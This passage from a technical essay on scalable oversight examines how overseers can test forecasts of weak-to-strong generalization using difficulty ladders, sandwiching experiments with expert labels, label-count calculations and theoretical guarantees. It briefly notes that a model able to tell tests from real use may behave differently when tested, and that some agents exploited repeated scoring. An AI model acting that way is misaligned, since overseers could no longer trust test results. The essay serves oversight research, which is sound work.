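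*k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) reports an encouraging result. It varied the complexity of tasks by removing classes from image datasets, and the forecast put the results in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. But this is a mild change, since the images and correct answers stay the same and only the number of categories differs.

Other results are much less stable. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022) draws on more than 715,000 experiments and shows that small changes in the set-up can change which forecast looks best. No forecast was best in every scenario. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, computed several forecasts on different random samples of the same medical datasets and found that the predicted rankings of the pretrained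 models changed from sample to sample. Overall, the forecasts agreed poorly with the actual rankings after fine-tuning.

Claßen and colleagues also describe an earlier study of seven such forecasts on melanoma, breast cancer and brain tumour images. The forecasts had worked well on ordinary photographs, but none was reliable on the medical images. It isn't certain that the change of images caused this, because most of these forecasts aim to predict plain accuracy, and the study instead used a version that gives rare and common diseases equal weight.

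These results show that forecasts based on representations can work well in one field and poorly in another, and that researchers discovered this only by checking the forecasts against labels in the second field. They don't show that Xue and colleagues' norm would fail in the same way, because choosing a pretrained model is a different problem from choosing a weak supervisor.

### A difficulty ladder

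A fair test would make the forecast do repeatedly what an overseer wants it to do once, which is to predict results on questions harder than any used to develop it. With ten bins of labelled questions, it could work like this:

1. Use the labels in bins 1 to 3 to choose the forecast's settings and a formula that converts its output into a predicted student error. Then freeze both.
2. Compute and record predictions for bin 4, using only its unlabelled questions.
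3. Train students on weak labels for bin 4 and measure their errors with the trusted labels.
4. Add bin 4 to the data for fitting the forecast, predict bin 5, and continue up to bin 10.

The predictions should also have to beat a simple forecast that copies the result from the previous bin. If student error rises smoothly with difficulty, copying will be nearly accurate, and a more complicated forecast is useful only if it is more accurate still.

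An overseer may need to predict more than one bin ahead, so the test should include longer jumps. The ten bins allow seven predictions one bin ahead, six predictions two bins ahead, and so on down to a single prediction seven bins ahead, which uses bins 1 to 3 to predict bin 10. The test therefore gives the least evidence about the longest jumps, which probably most resemble the overseer's situation.

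The difficulty scale also matters. Because human and model difficulty are so weakly related, questions sorted by school grade might not get harder for the models at all. Sorting them by how often the weak supervisor gets them wrong would make sense, since the overseer's problem is that the supervisor's labels get worse as tasks get harder. Researchers could then repeat the test with questions sorted by difficulty for strong models.

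The hardest tasks are difficult to rank. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, sets its difficulty levels from the scores of one model, Sonnet 5. The levels stayed in order for a different model, GLM 5.3, except at the boundary between the two hardest levels of document tasks. Sonnet 5 had scored zero on all 12 tasks in the top level, so its scores could not separate them from other tasks on which it also scored zero. Kordi and colleagues had a similar problem with a more complicated version of their difficulty model, which placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the scale. They chose the simpler Rasch model partly for this reason.

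Even a well-built ladder stops at the last bin with trusted labels. A forecast that is accurate at every step up to bin 10 could still fail in bin 11, and the results from the first ten bins can't rule that out. This boundary is a particular concern because it lies where people stop being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. On questions they understand, their mistakes may be mostly slips, which a student can often filter out. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on the research judgements people find hardest to supervise. A student can learn systematic mistakes and repeat them. If the type of mistake changes at the boundary, a forecast fitted below it may predict too large a gain above it.

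### Eight successes out of eight

Suppose a forecast correctly picks the better of two supervisors on all eight proxy tasks, and this test was set in advance. That would be good evidence that the forecast beats guessing, since random guesses would all be correct only once in 256 attempts. It would be much weaker evidence about how often the forecast fails.

If the forecast fails on a share p of tasks, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − p)⁸. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results, we set this chance to 5%:

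(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

With 95% confidence, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 31%. One failure in the eight tests would raise this limit to 47%. Lowering it to 10% takes 29 successes without a failure, and 5% takes 59. By the same calculation, ten successes out of ten on the hidden benchmarks of Chen and colleagues leave a failure rate of up to 26%.

These figures assume that the tests are independent. Bowkis and colleagues warn that pieces of safety evidence often share methods and assumptions, so they can all be wrong together. Xue and colleagues' eight datasets, for example, come from three set-ups with one strong model each. If a forecast always succeeded or failed on all the datasets in a set-up together, eight successes would count as only three independent ones, and the limit would rise to 63%.

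The calculation also assumes that the target task is drawn in the same way as the proxy tasks. In practice, the selection depends on trusted labels, which the proxy tasks have and the target lacks. More proxy tasks would narrow the limit without making the target more like them. The assumption also fails if the model can distinguish tests from real use, because its behaviour on the proxy tasks then shows only how it behaves when tested.

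With eight independent successes, an overseer could claim with 95% confidence that the forecast picks the better supervisor on at least 69% of tasks drawn the same way as the proxies. Success on a difficulty ladder would also support the claim that the forecast's accuracy held up as questions became harder, up to the last labelled bin. To extend either claim to the target task, the overseer has to assume that accuracy doesn't drop beyond that bin and that the models behave on the target task as they did in the tests. The overseer has no confidence level for either assumption, so the 69% doesn't apply to the target task.

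## What can expert labels show, and how many are needed?

Some tasks lack trusted labels only because the people overseeing the model are not experts. A company's managers may be unable to tell whether a contract protects them, even though a good lawyer could. The overseer can then pay experts to label a small sample and use those labels only to measure how well the student did, not to train it. The overseer no longer has to extrapolate from an easier task, but expert time costs money and experts make mistakes.

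### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a similar arrangement, called sandwiching, as practice for overseeing models that know more than their overseers. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgements, using the model and any tools they can build. Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, which was trained on a great deal of medical text but tended to write like a random internet user. In the discussion under the post, Cotra endorsed the strict condition that no data from the experts should enter the training process. Otherwise, the exercise could become ordinary training on expert answers.

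*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed this into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it performs well, and experts then check whether the non-experts were right. In the outer loop, researchers improve the non-experts' method and repeat the process. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because on a real target task there would be no experts to report a failure.

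Their own experiment was a simplified version. Participants could chat with an AI assistant but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from a collection called MMLU. The other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
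| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, but the study was small and used a 2022 model. Each task had five participants and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task who scored too high without help to count as a non-expert (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories).

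They also showed participants the correct answer after each question. This helped participants find strategies that worked, but it removed what may be the hardest part of the problem, which is knowing without the answers when a method has become reliable. The participants' confidence was a poor substitute for the answers. When the weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

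### Later studies with human judges

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the result. On the exam questions, but not the story questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that people often answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy is more accurate than the person or the model alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't, but it stops helping once the model knows nearly everything the person does.

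Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, subjects most participants would know very little about. In the first, 192 people scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to a model that was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Reading arguments for both options made no clear difference overall, but it helped on questions where the model was wrong.

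The second study gave 106 people 48 questions each and about 20 minutes of online research per question. After reading the model's answer and doing their research, participants became more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the part of the study that paid $15 for each correct answer. Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and were just as accurate on average, at 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than anyone in the main study.

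More elaborate help can improve people's judgement, but not nearly enough to make their labels trustworthy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The questions covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so an overseer who used the debate judges' labels would still have a very weak supervisor.

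Results also depend on what the non-experts lack. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage under discussion, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than judging it better. Researchers can easily create non-experts by hiding a text or imposing a time limit, and the correct answers are easy to establish. But a forecast that works under these conditions may not work when the supervisor lacks years of training.

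Some recent sandwiching experiments involve few people. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a method for helping non-experts specify a website. In the main comparison, one language model played the non-expert, and another judged the result against requirements that language models had written from real websites. Zhou and colleagues also ran smaller checks with people. Using models in place of people makes large experiments affordable, but for validating a forecast it brings back the problem of reference answers that come from related models.

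### A blind test of a forecast

Ansh describes training a student without the available answers, and then using them to score it, as a form of sandwiching. The same set-up can test a forecast if the overseer commits to the prediction before anyone opens the experts' labels:

1. Write down what the forecast predicts, such as "the student will be more accurate than its supervisor", and define the pool of inputs this applies to.
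2. Compute the forecast from the models and unlabelled inputs. Give the prediction, along with every setting used, to someone outside the project.
3. Train the student on the weak labels, without using expert labels to decide when to stop.
4. Draw a new random sample of inputs and record both models' answers.
5. Have experts answer the sampled questions without seeing what either model said.
6. Open the experts' labels, calculate the gain, and compare it with the prediction once.

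Step 2 prevents the overseer from tuning the forecast on measured outcomes, and step 6 prevents the repeated scoring that some of Wen and colleagues' agents exploited. Step 5 is there because Recchia and colleagues found that people who have seen a model's answer tend to become more confident in it. The labels are good for only one blind test, so an overseer who changes the forecast after seeing the result needs new labels.

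Tests of Xue and colleagues' norm have to replace the non-expert with a small model, because nobody can compute the norm for a person. Tests of Shin and colleagues' overlap density might be able to use real non-experts, since people can report how confident they are.

### How many labels one gain requires

Suppose the supervisor and the student answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, they disagree on 20% of them, and the student is 5 percentage points more accurate. Of the 200 questions they disagree on, the student is right on 125 and the supervisor on 75, a difference of 50 questions, or 5% of the total.

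Score each question +1 if only the student is right, −1 if only the supervisor is right, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the gain. If d is the disagreement rate and g is the gain, the variance of one score is d − g², which here is 0.2 − 0.05² = 0.1975. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. For it to just exclude zero when the estimate equals the true gain, the number of questions n must satisfy

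1.96 × √(0.1975/n) = 0.05, so n = 0.1975 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 300

With 300 questions, however, the overseer has only about an even chance of a clear result, because the estimate will fall below 5 points roughly half the time. An 80% chance requires about 620 questions, which we get by replacing 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

Experts only have to label the questions on which the two models disagree. When the models agree, they are either both right or both wrong, and the score is 0 in either case. So 300 questions require about 60 expert labels, and 620 require about 125.

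| True gain | Questions for the interval to just exclude zero | Expert labels | Questions for an 80% chance | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 300 | 60 | 620 | 125 |
| 2.5 points | 1,200 | 250 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 1 point | 7,700 | 1,500 | 15,700 | 3,100 |

The overseer can count disagreements before hiring any experts, then use that count to work out how many labels they would need to detect a given gain. The same gain takes more labels to detect when the models disagree more often. If they disagreed on 40% of questions and the gain were still 5 points, the number of labels needed would rise from 60 to about 245, because the student would be right in only 56% of disagreements instead of 62.5%.

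Experts can skip the questions on which the models agree only when estimating the gain. To estimate the student's error, they have to label those questions too, since both models could be wrong. An overseer who expects an error of about 10% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points needs about 140 labels on randomly chosen questions.

This calculation also assumes that an expert can say which answer is correct. If experts can only rule out answers in their own fields, as in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, each label provides less information. On open-ended questions, there may be no list of answers to rule out.

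### When experts make random mistakes

On a yes-or-no question where the models disagree, a wrong expert label credits the wrong model. If experts are wrong 20% of the time at random, the measured gain shrinks from 5 points to 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 points. The variance hardly changes, so the overseer needs about 850 questions instead of 300, and 170 expert labels instead of 60. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the overseer needs about 1,740 questions and 350 labels. An overseer who knows the error rate can estimate the true gain by dividing the measured gain by 0.6, but this widens the interval by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

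A 20% error rate for experts is probably optimistic on some tasks. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a test in which 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise compared AI-written research reports. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, which was more often than two experts agreed with each other. If one report in each pair really is better and experts err independently at a rate e, two experts agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). This probability is 68% when e is 20%, so agreement below 68% implies a higher error rate. The test had only ten pairs of reports, so this is a rough guide.

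Asking three experts about each question and taking the majority answer reduces a random error rate of 20% to about 10%. But if there are plenty of questions, labelling each one once uses less expert time. The overseer would need 170 disagreements labelled once, or about 97 labelled three times, which takes about 290 labels. Repeated labels make more sense when questions are scarce, or on a small subset to estimate how often experts disagree.

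### When experts share the supervisor's mistakes

Random mistakes by the experts make a gain harder to detect, but if the experts share the supervisor's mistakes, a gain can look like a loss. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the student is right in 125 disagreements and the supervisor in 75. If the experts make the same mistake as the supervisor on 40 of the 125, and no other mistakes, they will count 85 for the student and 115 for the supervisor. The measured gain is then −3 percentage points, when the true gain is +5.

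These experts were wrong on only 4% of the questions. Each shared mistake lowers the student's score by one point and raises the supervisor's by one, so 25 of them would have been enough to erase the gain. Collecting more labels from the same experts only narrows the interval around −3. Comparing the experts with one another does not expose the problem, because they all make the same mistake.

In weak-to-strong experiments, the experts and the supervisor are quite likely to share mistakes. If the experts who score the student also wrote the answers that trained the supervisor, the supervisor may pick up their systematic errors, which will then count as correct. The same could happen with a human supervisor who learned the subject from the experts' textbooks. Experts can also err in the student's favour, for example if they read its persuasive explanations before answering, and the measured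 gain would then be too high.

The overseer could reduce the overlap by using one group of experts to train the supervisor and another, with a different background, to score the student. The overseer could also pick some disagreements at random and have experts spend much longer on them, with access to evidence that nobody used for the original labels. The sample should include cases where the experts sided with the student and cases where they sided with the supervisor, because rechecking only one kind would bias the result in the other direction.

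### Li and Cai's results on trusted labels

The label count above is a special case of a more general result. In Li and Cai's gain identity, trusted labels are needed only for the missing average, ⟨f, q⟩, where q is the supervisor's answer minus the student's. With yes-or-no answers, q is zero wherever the two models agree, so those questions need no labels.

They prove that the number of trusted labels needed to determine the sign of a gain grows in proportion to

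(σ²/γ²) × log(1/δ)

where σ measures the noise in the labels, γ is the margin by which the gain differs from zero, and δ is the acceptable chance of getting the sign wrong. A margin one fifth as large therefore takes 25 times as many labels, as in the table. Reducing the acceptable chance of error from 5% to 0.5% less than doubles the number. The rate has a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no cleverer use of the labels would improve on it by more than a constant factor.

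An overseer may want to know the signs of many gains at once, and the number of labels this takes depends on how similar the missing averages are. In Li and Cai's simulations, when all the averages were the same, about 100 to 110 labels were enough to get every sign right with 90% probability, whether there were 2 averages or 256. When the averages were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 averages to 749 for 256.

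Li and Cai also warn against using the same labels to choose a mixture of supervisors and to compute an ordinary interval for its gain. The search tends to pick mixtures that happened to do well on those labels, so the interval would be too narrow. They provide a wider interval that holds for all mixtures within a set range, including one chosen this way.

**Choosing among supervisors.** The cost is different if the overseer only wants a good mixture of supervisors and does not need to know whether training helps. Li and Cai measure the regret, which is how much higher the resulting student's error is than that of a student trained on the best mixture. They give a method whose expected regret with n labels is at most

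v² × (number of unresolved directions)/n

where v² is a limit on the average squared size of the part of the labels that the overseer's existing knowledge doesn't explain. With v² = 1, two unresolved directions and 200 labels, the limit is 0.01. In simulations, doubling the number of directions from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8 roughly doubled the regret each time. The number can be fractional and is smaller when the overseer knows exactly how the supervisors learned from the correct answers. For language models nobody has such equations, so it can be as high as one less than the number of supervisors.

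This formula contains no margin. If two students are almost equally good, finding the better one takes many labels, but choosing the wrong one does little harm. So an overseer may have enough labels to choose among supervisors but not enough to show that training is better than using a supervisor directly.

An overseer could also use the expert labels for training. For a simplified Gaussian setting, Li and Cai show that combining weak supervisors with trusted labels can beat any method that uses only the labels. This requires that the labels be few relative to the complexity of the task and that some mixture of supervisors already capture most of the answer. With enough expert labels, an overseer may do better to train on them directly, and would then not need a weak-to-strong forecast.

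A random sample can miss a rare kind of input altogether. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the task, a sample of 300 questions has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of containing none, and a sample of 620 has a 54% chance. Li and Cai prove that the resulting regret depends on how common each kind of input is, how large its correct answers could be, and how likely the sample is to miss it. Rare inputs add little to the average error if the possible errors on them are modest, but they can account for most of it if those errors are very large.

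Accuracy on yes-or-no questions counts every mistake equally, so the measured gain may look good even if the student fails on a rare kind of question where mistakes have serious consequences. Overseers who can guess which cases might be dangerous should label extra examples of them and report those results separately. Li and Cai's theory covers only randomly sampled labels, so it can't be used to calculate how much this would reduce the number of labels needed. Labeling extra examples also doesn't help with rare cases that nobody has thought of.

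### Testing the forecast instead of one student

The 125 expert labels can show that one student is better than its supervisor, but this counts as only one success for the forecast. Labelling another 10,000 questions from the same task would measure the student's gain more precisely, but the forecast would still have been right on only one task.

As with proxy tasks, the overseer needs 29 independent successes and no failures to show with 95% confidence that the forecast fails at most 10% of the time. If each test has an 80% chance of giving a clear result, this takes about 36 tasks on average. At 125 expert labels per task, the overseer needs about 4,500 labels, or about 12,500 if experts make random errors 20% of the time. Recchia and colleagues paid non-experts $17.50 per question, and at that price 4,500 labels would cost about $79,000. Experts would charge more, and the overseer also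 has to train 36 students.

These figures assume that the true gain is 5 points on every task, and smaller gains would take many more labels to detect. Discarding unclear results could also hide failures, because the forecast is probably most likely to get the sign wrong when the gain is close to zero. It would be better to report the tasks with unclear results too, or to decide beforehand that gains below a certain size don't matter. A fair test of the sign should also include some tasks with negative gains.

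Spreading the labels over more tasks is usually better for an overseer who wants to know whether a forecast of the gain is too high or too low on average. Suppose the forecast's errors vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the overseer can collect 600 labels on disagreements like those above.

| Tasks | Labels per task | Standard error of the average forecast error |
|---|---|---|
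| 5 | 120 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 60 | 1.5 points |
| 30 | 20 | 1.1 points |

With 20 labels per task, the overseer would learn very little about any one student but more about the forecast. But each additional task requires another training run and perhaps experts from another field.

### Are these tasks hard enough?

The main objection to sandwiching is that it can only test tasks that experts can label, while overseers most need forecasts for tasks that no one can judge. Cotra raised the same issue in an appendix to the original proposal, asking how anyone would verify that a model was doing its best once it was better than all humans at something.

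Cotra replied that methods that work in sandwiching experiments have a good chance of continuing to work. Cotra argued that if the same tools helped people at several levels of ability, in several fields, without using the experts' knowledge, there is no particular reason for them to fail when the model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This is plausible for a small step, and it suggests testing forecasts with several groups of supervisors, such as the general public, students and junior professionals, to see whether accuracy falls as the gap between supervisor and expert widens. If it does, the forecast would be a poor candidate for use beyond expert level.

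Expert labels become less useful near that boundary. When the student is much less capable than the experts, most of their disagreements are the student's mistakes. As the student catches up, more of the disagreements will be the experts' mistakes, and a student that corrects an error shared by supervisor and experts will be marked wrong. A good forecast could therefore look wrong just as the student becomes better than the experts.

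Expert labels are also most informative in fields where experts agree on what a good answer is. One commenter on Cotra's post pointed out that people largely agree on the standards for judging medical advice, but not on the standards for every question involved in building AI that does good things. An overseer can pay philosophers to label moral questions, but a student's agreement with one group of them would be weak evidence that the student is right.

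Even so, the gap between ordinary overseers and experts matters in practice. Companies can't afford to have specialists check every answer, and much of the feedback used in training comes from non-specialists. Another commenter compared the problem to a business owner who knows what they want from a contract but not the law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. The commenter argued that people have faced this problem for centuries without a good solution. A forecast that works for such cases would be useful even if it never applied to superhuman tasks.

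### What the overseer can claim

If one blind test gives a 95% interval above zero for the student's accuracy minus its supervisor's, the overseer can claim with 95% confidence that the student is more accurate on questions from the sampled pool. This assumes that the experts do not share too many of either model's mistakes and that the student behaves the same way when no expert will check its answers. The result is only weak evidence that the forecast is reliable, because the forecast has been right only once.

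If the forecast clearly got the sign of the gain right on 29 independent tasks, with no failures, the overseer could also claim with 95% confidence that it gets the sign right on at least 90% of tasks that are chosen in the same way and have a gain large enough to measure. That would justify using the forecast on a new task of this kind without hiring experts again, but not trusting it as much on a task where the experts can't tell which model is right.

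## What do guarantees from theory alone provide?

A theorem could apply to a target task that no expert can judge, because its conclusion holds wherever its assumptions do. The overseer then has to check the assumptions instead of the forecast. This helps only if the assumptions are easier to check, but every guarantee discussed here assumes something about the correct answers.

### The misfit bound

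*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves the simplest guarantee, which is that a student's gain is at least as large as its misfit. Measuring misfit takes no trusted labels, so where the theorem applies, the overseer learns that the student is better than its supervisor, and by at least how much. (This comes too late to be a forecast, but training only an output layer is cheap.)

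The supervisor can make any mistakes at all. The assumptions concern the student:

- The functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This is true of an output layer on a frozen representation.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels.
- The correct answers are in the set too, so a ceiling model would make no errors.

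The proof is geometric. Treat the correct answers f, the supervisor's answers g and the student's predictions s as points, with the squared distance between two points equal to their average squared difference. Then s is the point of the student's set closest to g. A point a small fraction t of the way from s to f is also in the set, by convexity, and its squared distance from g is

||g − s||² − 2t⟨g − s, f − s⟩ + t²||f − s||²

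If ⟨g − s, f − s⟩ were positive, this would be smaller than ||g − s||² for small t, and s would not be the closest point after all. So the angle at s between the directions to g and f is at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two:

||g − f||² ≥ ||g − s||² + ||s − f||²

In words, the supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error.

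For example, suppose the correct answers are at (0, 0), the supervisor is at (3, 2), and the student can reach any point on the horizontal axis. The student moves to (3, 0). The supervisor's error is 13, the student's is 9, and both the misfit and the gain are 4. If the student can only reach points between 0 and 2 on the axis, it moves to (2, 0), where the misfit is 5 and the gain is 9.

### When the student can't express the truth

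If the correct answers move to (0, 2), off the axis, the student that can use the whole axis still goes to (3, 0) and still has a misfit of 4. But the supervisor's error becomes 9 and the student's becomes 13, so the gain is −4.

The same thing happens in the two-world example, where the supervisor answers 2u + z + v and the student learns 2u + z. Li and Cai also describe a version, called world C here, in which the student can express the correct answer.

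| | Correct answer | Can the student express it? | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | u/2 + v | No | 1 | −1 |
| World B | −(u/2 + v) | No | 1 | 3 |
| World C | u/2 | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 1. That is correct in world C, happens to be correct in world B, and is wrong in world A. The unlabelled data are identical in all three worlds, so the overseer cannot use them to detect that the third assumption has failed.

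This can happen with less contrived models. In the simulations where a model with better representations taught one with worse representations, the student's loss in accuracy was about equal to the misfit. An overseer who was wrong about which model had the better representations would have mistaken that loss for an improvement.

### The bound on real data

A second theorem in the same paper allows for a ceiling model that makes errors and for a finite number of training inputs. It subtracts several terms from the guaranteed gain. One grows with the square root of the ceiling model's error. The others shrink with the fourth root of the number of weakly labelled inputs, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many inputs. The theorem doesn't give the constants that multiply the terms, so an overseer can't calculate the guaranteed gain.

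Experiments on three molecular datasets suggest that the extra terms matter. Without them, the student's error should be no higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. Averaged over three data splits, it was higher for all eight supervisors on all three datasets. In one case the upper limit was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the student's error was 1.39. The student's gain over the supervisor still rose and fell with the misfit.

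The limit worked better for ranking supervisors. On two of the datasets, the supervisor with the lowest limit produced the student with the lowest error. On the third, it produced a student with an error of 5.00, while the best student had an error of 3.84. However, calculating the limit requires the supervisor's error, and therefore trusted labels. Without them, the theorem guarantees only that the student improves on the supervisor and gives no limit on the student's error.

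### Expansion

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a different kind of guarantee, for classification. Suppose a student almost always gives a film review and its paraphrases the same answer. If the supervisor correctly labels paraphrases of many of the reviews it mislabels, the student can't copy the mistakes without also contradicting correct labels. Fitting the supervisor's labels as well as possible then moves the student towards the correct answers.

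They call the property behind this expansion. Take a group of correctly labelled inputs that the student also gets right. If the group contains 80% of the correctly labelled inputs, and 68% of the wrongly labelled inputs have a paraphrase in it, the ratio is 0.68/0.8 = 0.85. The expansion c is the lowest such ratio over all sufficiently large groups that some possible student could produce. For inputs with the same correct answer, on which the supervisor's error rate is α,

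student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c) + (2α/(1 − 2α)) × unstable share

The unstable share is the proportion of inputs where a paraphrase can change the student's answer. The theorem requires α to be below one half, and both the disagreement and the unstable share to be fairly small. A second version allows students to change their answer on a few paraphrases of every input.

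Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a very crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. It labelled 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on a pretrained text representation. The table covers the labelled reviews and shows the worst of five training runs.

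| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the weak labels | 12% | 29% |
| Computed limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The limit was below the supervisor's error only for negative reviews, which were also the only reviews where the student consistently improved on its supervisor. The limits are not complete guarantees, because they come from a tighter version of the formula and leave out the term for unstable inputs. For reviews that the supervisor left unlabelled, which the theory also covers, the actual error was 16% on negative reviews (limit 37%) and 29% on positive reviews (limit 33%).

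The student's representation also matters. A student that could only count words learned nothing beyond the rule and scored 50% on the full test set, compared with 82% for this student.

Overseers can test expansion on a sample, but they need correct labels to know which inputs the supervisor labels wrongly and which ones the student gets right. Lang and colleagues also used a model trained on correct labels to reject paraphrases that changed the correct answer. An overseer with this information could measure the student's error directly.

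The test is also incomplete, because finding the group with the lowest ratio is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues instead retrained the student on five random subsets and took the lowest ratio they saw. The true minimum could be lower, which would weaken the guarantee. The theory is probably most useful to an overseer on proxy tasks, where it can help explain why a student improved on some kinds of input and not others.

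### Students that could copy every mistake

The misfit bound gives little information about a student that can reproduce its supervisor exactly, because the student's misfit may be close to zero. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) shows that such a student can still succeed. The student in the paper fits every weak label in its training data, including the wrong ones. The supervisor's accuracy on yes-or-no questions is close to 50%, yet the student's approaches 100% with enough weak labels.

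This works because the strong model's representation emphasises the feature that determines the correct answer. The supervisor's labels contain a faint trace of this feature buried in noise. The student picks up the trace easily and spreads the noise thinly over a huge number of minor features, where it has little effect on new inputs. If λ is the strength of the true signal in the student's predictions relative to everything else, its accuracy is

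1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

This gives 53% for λ = 0.1, 75% for λ = 1 and 97% for λ = 10.

Whether λ grows or shrinks depends on the number of weak labels. Suppose the supervisor learned from n correct labels, both models have n² features, and both emphasise the same √n of them. The emphasised features have about n^0.8 times the variance of the others in the strong model, but only n^0.4 times in the supervisor. Wu and Sahai's conditions imply that the strong model ends up guessing if it is trained on n^1.05 weak labels and becomes nearly perfect if it is trained on n^1.15. For n = 10,000, those are about 16,000 and 40,000 labels. But the theorem covers only the limit as n grows, so it does not predict the accuracy at n = 10,000.

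An overseer could examine most of the assumptions without trusted labels, since they concern the distribution of the features and how much each one varies. The exception is the assumption that the correct answer depends on a single emphasised feature. Wu and Sahai say that this rarely holds in practice, and that without it the switch would be between two intermediate error rates instead of between guessing and perfect accuracy.

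### Students that learn more than an output layer

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a simple non-linear student whose possible functions don't form a convex set. The correct answer is a curved function of the input's component along one direction, which the student has to find by gradient descent. The student fails from a random starting point even when trained on correct answers. Pretraining helps by starting it close enough to the right direction.

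Training on weak labels provably pulls the student towards the truth when the student is inside a certain region around the truth but more than φ/μ away from it. Here φ is an upper bound on how much the supervisor's mistakes distort each training step, and μ is the strength of the pull. Within that distance, the supervisor's bias can stop further progress.

The proof covers only a small region. This region extends at most 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the true direction, depending on which of three common non-linear functions is used, although in simulations training succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. At 6.1 degrees the distance is about 0.11, so even in the most favourable case the proof guarantees a pull only if φ is less than about a tenth of μ.

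The theorem explains why pretraining might be necessary. Yao and colleagues found a matching pattern in hundreds of checkpoints from real language models, with weak-to-strong generalization appearing fairly abruptly as pretraining progressed. But an overseer without trusted labels cannot check the theorem's main conditions, which concern how well the pretraining data match the truth and how biased the supervisor is.

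### Recovering the missing information

Li and Cai instead examine three kinds of extra assumption, each of which can recover at least part of what unlabelled data leave undetermined.

**Known training rules.** Suppose the overseer knows exactly how each supervisor learned from the correct answers, such as by least squares on known features. The supervisors' answers then reveal part of the truth. If one supervisor could use only u, its answers show how strongly the correct answer depends on u. The part of the truth that no supervisor could pick up remains hidden. Li and Cai define a student's leakage as the part of its predictions that lies in the same hidden directions, and prove what they call the leakage law:

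- Unlabelled data determine all the gains exactly when none of the students has any leakage.
- They determine how all the students compare exactly when every student has the same leakage.

In the earlier example with two well-trained supervisors, one answers u, the other answers v, and z is hidden. Their students predict (u − v + 2z)/6 and its negative, so the leakages are z/3 and −z/3. These leakages are nonzero and unequal, and unlabelled data do not determine the gains or the ranking.

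We can know how two students rank without knowing their gains. In another of their examples, the correct answer is u + v + cz, where c is unknown. The first supervisor answers u + v, the second answers u, and both students have a leakage of z/2. The first student's error is always 1 lower than the second's. But the first student's gain is c − 1/2, which is negative if c is 0 and positive if c is 1.

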